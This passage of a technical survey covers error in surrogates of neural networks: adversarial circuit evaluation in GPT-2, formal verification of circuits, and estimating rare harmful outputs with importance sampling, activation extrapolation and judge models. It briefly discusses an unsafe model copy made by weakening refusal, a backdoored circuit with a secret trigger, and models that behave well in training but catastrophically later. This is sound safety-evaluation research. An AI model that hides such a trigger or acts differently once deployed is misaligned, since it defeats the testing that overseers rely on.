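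A surrogate can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how often a threshold event happens. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, define failure as a value below zero and consider a full model whose value is always zero, so it never fails. A surrogate that always returns −1/N gets arbitrarily close to this model as N grows, yet predicts certain failure for every N. In a second example, half the inputs fail and the rest lie exactly on the threshold. Polynomial surrogates of any degree oscillate around the threshold and give a failure probability of about three quarters. Both examples put an unusually large share of inputs on the threshold, and the effect is smaller when few inputs come near it.

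Their remedy is to use the surrogate for most inputs and run the full model whenever the surrogate's value is within a distance γ of the threshold. This method can misclassify an input only if the surrogate is wrong by more than γ. For a surrogate with a root-mean-square error of σ, the failure probability is accurate to within ε if

γ > σ/√ε.

If σ is 0.01 degrees, an accuracy of 0.001 requires γ to be about 0.32 degrees, and an accuracy of one in a million requires 10 degrees. If the surrogate's error were at most 0.01 degrees on every input, a γ of 0.01 degrees would be enough. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) lists the dependence of γ on the error norm as a notable drawback and describes an iterative version that is less sensitive to the choice of γ but still needs runs of the full model.

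Another approach is to ask when the temperature crosses the threshold instead of whether it does. In *Error estimation and uncertainty quantification for first time to a threshold value*, Chaudhry, Estep and colleagues (2020) show that the error in the crossing time is at most the error in the temperature divided by the slowest rate at which the temperature changes near the crossing. If the temperature is wrong by half a degree and changes by at least 0.1 degrees per second, the time is wrong by at most five seconds. If the slowest rate is 0.001 degrees per second, the limit is 500 seconds. They estimate the error by solving two dual problems, one for the temperature and one for its rate of change. *Error estimation for the time to a threshold value* (2021) extends the method to partial differential equations. If the temperature crosses the threshold several times and the surrogate is inaccurate,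 the estimate can refer to a later crossing instead of the first. Chaudhry and colleagues also assume that the temperature in the full model crosses the threshold, so an engineer cannot use their method to find out whether the bolt will overheat.

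## Searching for the inputs where a circuit and its model disagree

A worst case over a declared set of outputs takes the inputs as given. One can also fix the measure of disagreement and search for the input that maximizes it. In an early test of this kind, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the inputs where three published circuits agreed least with their models. Researchers had previously judged circuits mostly by their average agreement over a task.

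- The circuit for indirect-object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the name "Tiffany".
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94.
- The docstring circuit, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs, reads a Python function and the start of its description, and names the next parameter to describe.

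### Replacing everything outside the circuit

Each circuit is a set of connections between a model's components, such as attention heads and MLPs. To run it, one has to choose what the connections outside it carry. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used resample ablation, which fills them with activations from another input, in this case a second sentence from the same task (the replacement input). For each connection outside the circuit, they subtracted the sending component's contribution on the original sentence and added its contribution on the replacement. This works because a transformer's components add their outputs together. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the swap should make little difference.

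For each task, they drew 1,000 test sentences and 1,000 replacement sentences and ran all million pairs. For each pair, they computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's next-token predictions.

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

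The IOI maximum came from the sentence about Tiffany, Sean and the basketball. In the replacement sentence, Samuel and Adam went to a garden, where Daniel gave a drink to someone. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". "Them" would be a natural ending for the replacement sentence, so it probably came from components outside the circuit.

Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and the other four involved a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all million pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces in the high percentiles, although it also did badly on some other objects and places. The mean alone would not have revealed this pattern. They suspect that romantic objects activate otherwise dormant parts of the model that the circuit leaves out, but they had not found the mechanism.

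Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one replacement input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often output "file", a word absent from the function it was supposed to describe. The greater-than circuit's top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. These cases were predictable. They paired a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a replacement year ending in 01, which allows almost any.

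The sizes of the divergences in the table call for some caution, because some are hard to reconcile with the outputs published beside them. In one IOI pair with a divergence of 13.50, the model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the top-ranked one must have a probability of at least 1/50,257. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, as is usual, any underestimate of that name's probability by the circuit can add at most 10.8 to the divergence, and the published scores suggest it adds far less.

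### Matched replacement sentences

One objection to the method is that the researchers who found these circuits had used more restricted replacements. In their IOI tests, for example, the two sentences had the same place and object and differed only in the names. Mixing a sentence about a basketball in a house with one about a drink in a garden might inflate the disagreement by giving the circuit contradictory details.

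uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of the IOI circuit does not depend on the place or the object, so changing them should be harmless. They also ran the check, with a million matched pairs for each task. The mean divergence fell to 0.59 for IOI, 1.38 for docstring and 0.08 for greater-than. The maxima were 8.83, 9.97 and 0.60.

For greater-than, the objection accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. For IOI, it accounts for most of the average but much less of the worst case. The mean divergence fell by 89% and the maximum by 40%, so the maximum rose from about three to fifteen times the mean. The published examples from this run also fit their scores. In one of the worst, the prompt says that Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model answered "Stephen", while the circuit put almost all its probability on "Jacob".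 One matched IOI pair in a thousand had a divergence above 3.85, more than six times the mean.

The choice of replacement can also affect which circuit researchers accept. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of equal-sized circuits, found by the same method, in which the circuit with the better agreement score did worse on held-out inputs. In one group of these pairs, with the outside components set to zero, the better-scoring circuit's held-out performance was lower by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

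### What a sample says about the maximum

The "adversarial" score in these experiments is the largest disagreement found in a random sample of inputs. The procedure does not use one bad input to look for a worse one, as an optimised attack would. The sentences also come from fixed templates, and the IOI template has only eight objects. Each maximum is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case disagreement, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect larger disagreements on inputs they did not test.

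Random sampling can give a guarantee for high percentiles. The 99.9th percentile is the divergence that all but one pair in a thousand stay at or below. An upper bound on it can be found by drawing n independent pairs, sorting their divergences, and taking the value at a slightly higher percentile of the sample. The binomial distribution gives the probability that this value is high enough. For 99.9% confidence with a margin of 0.05 percentage points, this takes 31,236 draws, and the bound is the sixteenth largest divergence. The largest divergence from only 6,905 draws would also be a valid bound with the same confidence, but usually a looser one.

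The million mixed pairs are not a million independent draws, because each sentence appears in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent draws, which is conservative. The sixth largest value among 1,000 draws is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with about 93% confidence. The matched pairs are independent draws, so the formula applies to them directly.

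A high percentile does not bound the maximum. KL divergence has no upper limit, so it could be arbitrarily large on the thousandth of pairs above the 99.9th percentile. If one pair in a million produces a catastrophic disagreement, 31,236 draws will miss it about 97% of the time. Estimating the probability of such rare events requires other methods.

A failure can also be hidden too well for any practical set of examples to reveal it. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) gives the example of a small logical circuit, not a part of a language model, that receives three binary numbers a, b and z and accepts them if z = a + b. A slightly altered circuit does the same, except that it accepts any b and z when a equals one secret value. If a has 30 bits, it has 2³⁰ possible values, or about a billion, so a random test uses the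 secret value about once in a billion tries. Each example tests only one possible secret, so ruling out all of them takes at least 2³⁰ examples.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence. Ruling out failures between the tested points requires reasoning from the weights.

### Proving agreement over a region

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this for image networks, using neural network verification software. A verifier takes a network, a continuous set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. They use α,β-CROWN, which calculates bounds on each neuron's value that hold for every input in the set. If the bounds on the output are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the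 problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

They define two properties. Write G(z) for the full network's output on an image z, and C(z) for the circuit's output when everything outside it has fixed values, zero in their experiments. The circuit is input-robust if

|G(z) − C(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region,

where δ is a chosen tolerance. The region contains every image that differs from one of three given images by at most ε in each pixel. It is a continuous set, so no amount of sampling could exhaust it.

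Patching robustness requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of G(x) whatever replacement values the components outside the circuit take. The circuit's input x stays fixed, and the replacement values can be any activations that the full network could produce for some z in the region. This is the continuous counterpart of running one IOI sentence with many different replacement sentences.

Verifiers normally check one network, but both properties compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore use what they call a siamese encoding. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed the same image to both, and treat the pair as one larger network that returns both sets of scores. The verifier can then bound the difference between two scores as it would any other output. For patching robustness, one half of the pair gets the fixed image x, and the other gets the varying image z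 and passes its activations to the components outside the circuit.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start from the whole network and try removing one component at a time. They remove a component only if the verifier can still prove the property without it. The search can stop too early if components cancel each other. They give the example of a circuit with three parts that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, combined by exclusive-or, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit returns x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller one that is still correct. They prove that this cannot happen when a circuit has to satisfy both properties at once and the regions meet certain conditions, because adding components then never breaks agreement.

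### Proven circuits against sampled ones

For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same removal procedure but checked agreement only on the three given images. They then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits were input-robust. The table gives averages over at least 100 sets of images for each network. The first two result columns are for the circuits checked on three images, and the last two are for the proven circuits.

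| Network | Components | ε | δ | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Proven: size | Proven: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 0.010 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (steering a taxiing aircraft) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

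(The MNIST network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons, 34 in all, although parts of the paper give the total as 31.)

The proven circuits are all robust by construction, so the informative results are how often the sampled circuits failed and how few extra components a proof requires. On MNIST, four out of five sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, and adding three or four neurons was enough to fix this. Finding a sampled circuit took under a second.

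The sampled circuits are a weak baseline because the procedure that found them tested no altered images, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined a million pairs. A search that also tried random or deliberately chosen alterations would probably have found more robust circuits with much less computation than a proof, although it could not have guaranteed their robustness.

Results for patching robustness were similar. Circuits found with the outside components set to zero passed the verifier's test 38% to 58% of the time, depending on the network. Setting those components to their average values gave 33% to 63%. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of the total for CIFAR-10. The proven CIFAR-10 circuits took about 90 minutes each and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so they hardly simplify the network.

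The replacement activations in these proofs come from slightly altered versions of one image. The changes in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's tests were larger, and even their matched IOI sentences had different names. A circuit proved patching-robust in this way could still fail if the replacement activations came from another photograph.

### The choices inside the proof

The proof, unlike a percentile, covers every input in the region, including those that a random sample would almost never reach. But someone still chooses the region, the tolerance and the outputs to compare.

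The regions are so small that, at the values of ε in the table, an altered road sign or photograph looks almost the same as the original. Larger regions need larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits stayed robust, and the proven circuits grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.75, most of the network. On TaxiNet, doubling ε to 0.01 left 7.91 of the eight filters in the proven circuit. A surrogate that keeps nearly all of the model matches it well but no longer makes it easier to understand.

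A larger tolerance makes the proof easier and the guarantee weaker. The scores here are logits, so if the other scores stay the same, raising one class's logit by δ multiplies its odds against any other class by e^δ. The odds can change by a factor of about 7 when δ = 2, and by a factor of about 148 when δ = 5, the road-sign tolerance.

In the main classification experiments, the verifier compared only the logit of the correct class. Suppose the full network gives an image of a 3 a logit of 8 for "3" and 6 for "8". A circuit that gives 7 for "3" and 9 for "8" is within the tolerance of 2 on the correct class, but it classifies the image as an 8. The proof does not limit the error in the logit for "8" because the verifier did not compare it.

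Hadad and colleagues tried two other comparisons on MNIST. The first required the circuit to keep the correct class ahead of the runner-up by at least half of the original margin. Of the sampled circuits, which averaged 5.2 neurons, 73% were robust, while the proven circuits averaged 12.0 neurons. The second required all ten logits to be within 4 of the full network's. Only 6% of the sampled circuits were robust, and the proven ones needed 28.1 neurons. This second comparison comes closest to a guarantee for outputs nobody specified, since it limits the error in anything one can compute from the ten logits. The limit is loose, however, because the circuit's odds between two digits can still differ from the full network's by a factor of e⁸, or nearly 3,000.

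The method is also hard to scale. Exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, so the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with network size. The MNIST network has 10,479 trainable parameters, while GPT-2 Small has 124 million. Hadad and colleagues accept that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to work on more models as verifiers improve.

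### Attempts to reach language models

Text also requires a different kind of region, because a slightly altered word vector usually corresponds to no word, whereas a slightly altered image is still an image. For a narrow template, one could try every sentence. An IOI template with 100 names, eight places and eight objects yields 633,600 sentences, few enough to run through GPT-2 Small. If the values outside the circuit were fixed, this would give the exact maximum for the template without a verifier. If any of those sentences could also supply the values outside the circuit, there would be about 400 billion pairs to run.

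Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do certify circuits in GPT-2 Small, for tasks that include IOI and greater-than, but they certify a different property. They run a circuit-finding method many times on random subsets of the example sentences. Components that appear in nearly every run are in the circuit, components that appear in almost none are out, and the method abstains on the rest. With high probability, a certified decision then stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the examples, where

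r = log(1.5 − τ)/log(p), rounded down.

Here p is the chance of dropping each example from a run, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers five changes. The certified circuits were at least as accurate as uncertified ones, with up to 80% fewer connections. The guarantee makes a circuit less likely to depend on a few odd examples, but it does not limit how much the circuit's output can differ from the model's, on the examples or anywhere else.

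Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to a proof of agreement for a language model. Their surrogates are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, not circuits for a task. They take a sentence, replace words with synonyms, and record the model's activations at one layer. They then draw a box around these activations and use a verifier to search for the smallest δ that bounds the surrogate's error in every coordinate, at every point in the box.

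An adversarial search over the same box gives a lower bound on the worst error, and the verifier gives an upper bound. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier's bound was typically below 1, about the size of the changes that the paraphrases caused in the model's own activations. Both bounds rose in later layers, so looser estimates from the verifier can't fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the later surrogates may be too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to reduce the verified error cut the upper bound by about 90%.

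Each check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, and the method also worked on larger open models such as Llama 3.2 1B. But each proof covers only one layer. To join them into a proof for the whole model, every possible output of one layer's box has to fit inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small. Until the proofs connect, a bound on the error in a layer's activations gives no bound on the error in the model's predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that errors introduced in Llama's early layers grew sharply on the way to the output.

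A box can also contain activations that no sentence produces. Ladner and Althoff took a request about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment and considered replacing "someone" with a synonym such as "somebody". They searched the space between the resulting activations and found a point where all four biology-related features were no longer among the eight most active. They did not show that any sentence reaches that point. The proven bound has to cover such points, so it may overstate the error on real text.

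No published work appears to prove that a task circuit in a language model agrees with the model over a whole region of inputs. Even a tight proof about a surrogate's activations would not solve the problem of missing features. Ladner and Althoff warn that a surrogate with too few features may have none for something unsafe in the model, and an auditor who reads only the features would miss it.

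## Estimating how often a named rare output occurs

A search for the worst input can show how badly a model fails, but not how often users will run into the failure. To estimate that frequency, testers first have to name the failure. The simplest method is then to draw inputs at random and count how many cause it.

### What clean tests rule out

If each use has probability p of producing the failure, the probability that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

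p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3. After n clean tests, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A million clean tests give a limit of three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses, they would need three billion clean tests, all drawn from the same distribution as the real uses.

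The limit is loose partly because each test gives only a yes or a no. Better methods also use the model's internal activations, or the probabilities it assigns to responses it did not produce.

### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task low-probability estimation. It requires a distribution D of inputs, a model M and a property C, which equals 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The goal is to estimate

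P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small for counting. A sample with no occurrences can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

They estimated how often a model's top-ranked next token is a particular target token, a property simple enough that they could check the answers. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions in which each token is drawn independently, such as random hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each model and distribution, they computed reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs, then picked up to 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model.

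### Making the trigger more likely

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, under which the target appears more often. Each occurrence counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under D. This weight offsets the oversampling, so the estimate is right on average.

For example, suppose one input in a million triggers the target under D and one in ten does under q, because q makes every triggering input 100,000 times as likely. Of 1,000 inputs drawn from q, about 100 trigger the target. Each gets a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/100,000)/1,000, or one in a million.

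Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to measure how much each token at each position raises the target's score, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. It chooses each token independently, so it can't favour a combination, such as a repeated word. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find combinations.

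Both methods return zero unless they find at least one trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given output is computationally infeasible, but treating the bits as random gives an estimate of the output's probability.

### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation avoids the search for a trigger. It fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The main version is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD):

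1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activation vector before the token scores.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would make the target win, and use its direction to split every recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

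Pairing every a with every b from 65,536 runs yields about 4.3 billion artificial activations. Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both large, and each is large in one input in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten have a large a and ten have a large b, but there is only about a 1% chance that even one input has both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 100 winning pairs out of 100 million, or one in a million. This estimate is correct if a and b are independent.

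A simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score of any token.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

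| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat QLD, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than giving every target the same probability. QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off at a higher loss than the search methods, so its remaining error must come from the assumption that a and b are independent.

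The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted using the reference probabilities of other targets. Someone estimating an unknown probability would have no such references.

### A new scoring rule and a different ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the calibration. Their scoring rule gives a finite loss to an estimate of zero. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

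p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give about the same loss. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the rule is the same as Wu and Hilton's.

They also propose a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 recorded activations and calculates, for each one, the target's score minus the highest other score. This margin is usually negative, and the target reaches the top score when the margin reaches zero. The method sets a threshold that 40% of the activations meet and replaces the rest with copies of those that meet it. It then moves each activation in 900 small random steps, which follow a distribution fitted to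 real activations and keep the margin from falling below the threshold. It raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the threshold is zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. A probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages, because 0.4²³ is just under a billionth.

The next table gives the average losses on Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
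|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The search methods now come last. They often found no trigger for the rarest targets and returned zero, and those zeros probably account for most of their losses. At α = 2, the formula gives a loss of about 300,000 for an estimate of zero when the true probability is 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high. Such zeros are especially dangerous in a safety test because they make the model look safe.

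None of the methods is precise. If every estimate were off by the same factor, that factor would be about 110 for a loss of 17 at α = 1.5, and about 1,300 for a loss of 67.

QLD's errors are mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest targets. Rescaling makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. In the earlier example, if a and b were never large in the same input, the true probability would be zero, but QLD would still return one in a million. Parulekar and Liu point out that language model activations have heavy tails and extreme outliers, which can survive the rescaling.

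Overestimation helps QLD at α = 2, where underestimates have a much higher loss. GA-AMLS is less biased, but its errors vary more from target to target and it takes 300 to 400 times as long. Some of its apparent advantage may come from noise in the reference probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the noisiest targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every model at α = 1.5.

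GA-AMLS can also estimate too low, the opposite error from QLD's. In a check on 12 targets among hexadecimal inputs, 8% of its estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% when a normal curve replaced its heavier-tailed fitted distribution. The same change made little difference for English words or Python code, so a tester couldn't have learned from those inputs that the normal curve was unsafe. Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence and "not certified bounds".

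### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A deployed model answers far more queries than any test contains, and it usually samples its responses at random, so a query that gets a harmless response once may get a harmful one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to predict failures that a small test did not produce. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it shows the named behaviour. Even if every response in a test is harmless, some queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

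They forecast the highest elicitation probabilities. They first convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). By a result from extreme-value theory, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a nearly straight line once the score is high enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor for each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the top query in 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, for the top query in 100,000.

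Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. They used 100,000 machine-written queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific sentence containing the dangerous fact, or of its key word, instead of judging whole responses. This measurement takes only one run of the model.

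They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Another method, which fitted one bell-shaped curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

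The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast could therefore be badly wrong.

Forecasts of the share of queries that would exceed a given elicitation probability were more accurate. When this share was too small to expect any such query in the test, the forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell-shaped curve.

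These forecasts extrapolate to a larger number of queries from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start asking different things, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### The fitted distribution as a surrogate

Activation extrapolation replaces the true distribution of activations with a simpler one, so the fitted distribution is itself a surrogate. The method uses it to estimate the probability of the small region where the model outputs the target. The surrogate can fit well overall and still get this probability badly wrong, just as a model can have a low average error and still fail in rare cases.

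Wu and Hilton report that far fewer than 65,000 runs are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian fit accurately, yet the fit's estimates of the tail were almost useless. In the forecasting experiments, a bell-shaped curve fitted to every score in the test did worse than a line through the top ten. To estimate how often such a rare output occurs, the surrogate has to fit the extremes, where there is the least data to check it.

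Importance sampling can also use a surrogate, but it corrects the surrogate's errors with the full model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed query. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They sample responses from the copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. These weights correct for the copy giving harmful responses more often than the original. To make the estimate less noisy, they keep the copy close to the original in other respects, for example by having the original finish a response that the copy has begun. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer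 samples.

Testers could also use an interpretable surrogate to find likely triggers, then run the full model on them and reweight the results. The surrogate's errors would make the estimate noisier without biasing it, as long as every trigger had some chance of being drawn. But if the surrogate did not reproduce the hazardous behaviour, the search would seldom reach the triggers, and the estimate would usually be far too low.

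### A judge model in place of a list

All these methods require testers to define the property C in advance. Wu and Hilton suggest that C can be broader than a single token. For example, testers could ask GPT-4 whether the model's code contains bugs and set C to 1 if the answer is yes. Similarly, they could set C to 1 if a judge model calls a response harmful.

A broad property covers some behaviour that nobody listed. For example, a judge might flag instructions for making a poison that the judge's designers had never heard of, because it can detect the general kind of harm. This covers the mildest sense of "unanticipated", in which the quantity could be measured but wasn't on the list. A judge is less useful for detecting deception, which may leave no sign in the response, and it can't flag a kind of harm that it can't identify. More samples don't help with either problem.

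Even for familiar harms, the judge's mistakes can swamp a very small probability. Let h be the true rate of harmful responses, f the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, and m the share of harmful ones that it misses. The rate it reports is

h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f.

Suppose h is one in a million, f is one in 1,000 and m is 10%. Of a million responses, the judge flags about 1,001, and on average only 0.9 of those are harmful. If h rose tenfold, the number of flags would rise by less than 1%. An estimation method could therefore measure the flagged rate perfectly and still provide almost no information about the rate of harm.

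Subtracting the false alarms would require knowing the false-alarm rate f to within about one part in 1,000, which would take around a billion responses already known to be harmless. Showing that a better judge has an f below one in a million would, by the 3/n rule, take three million harmless responses without a false alarm. Having people read the 1,001 flagged responses is more practical. This removes the false alarms but does not recover anything the judge missed.

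Angell and colleagues' results show how much can depend on f. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models and counted a response as harmful if a judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response to each request, the judge flagged 1.6% of the responses. When the model gave 10,000 random responses to each request, the judge flagged at least one response for 74% of the requests. Part of this increase could be error, because a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of the requests, which suggests that its error rate on Olmo's responses was below one in 10,000. The error rate may differ between models.

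Importance sampling can make this problem worse. Angell and colleagues tune the unsafe copy towards responses that the judge flags, including any harmless ones it tends to flag by mistake. The reweighting corrects for how often the copy produces such responses, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

Wu and Hilton consider a more ambitious use, in which the input distribution is wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet after release. Testers could then look for a model that behaves well in training and catastrophically later. To avoid false alarms, they would need a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could not meet it by accident. But a stricter definition leaves out more kinds of harm, which people or agents would have to propose as new properties.

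## Letting an adversary choose the quantities after the surrogate is fixed

People or agents can propose new properties before or after the builder finishes the surrogate. The order matters because a builder who knows the tests can fit the surrogate to them, while a chooser who sees the finished surrogate can target what the builder left out.

Suppose a builder can make a surrogate match the full model's refusal rate on medical questions or on chemistry questions, but not both, and its rate on the other group will be off by 0.3. If an adversary has to choose the test group before the surrogate is built, the builder matches that group and the measured error is zero. If the adversary chooses after the surrogate is fixed, they pick the other group and the measured error is 0.3. The surrogate is no worse in the second case, but the test is more informative.

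A builder can't fit a surrogate to tests picked after it is fixed, whether they are drawn at random or chosen by an adversary. But random tests are spread over every direction of error, while an adversary can concentrate on the worst one.

### A game between a chooser and a builder

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, analyse such a contest in general terms. To apply it to refusals, let f(x) be the full model's probability of refusing request x, and h(x) the surrogate's. A test is a function w that gives each request a weight between −1 and 1. Its result is

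E[w(x)(f(x) − h(x))],

where E is the average over requests from a distribution D. For example, a test with a weight of one on chemistry questions and zero elsewhere measures how much those questions contribute to the error in the overall refusal rate.

The players agree on a class of tests in advance, much as an engineer declares a set of outputs. Whenever the class includes a test w, it also includes −w. The chooser looks for a test w in the class whose result exceeds a threshold ε. If there is one, the builder replaces h with h + εw and the chooser looks again. The game ends when no test in the class gives a result above ε.

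It has to end fairly soon. Write d = f − h. After a correction, the difference is d − εw, and its mean square is

E[(d − εw)²] = E[d²] − 2εE[wd] + ε²E[w²].

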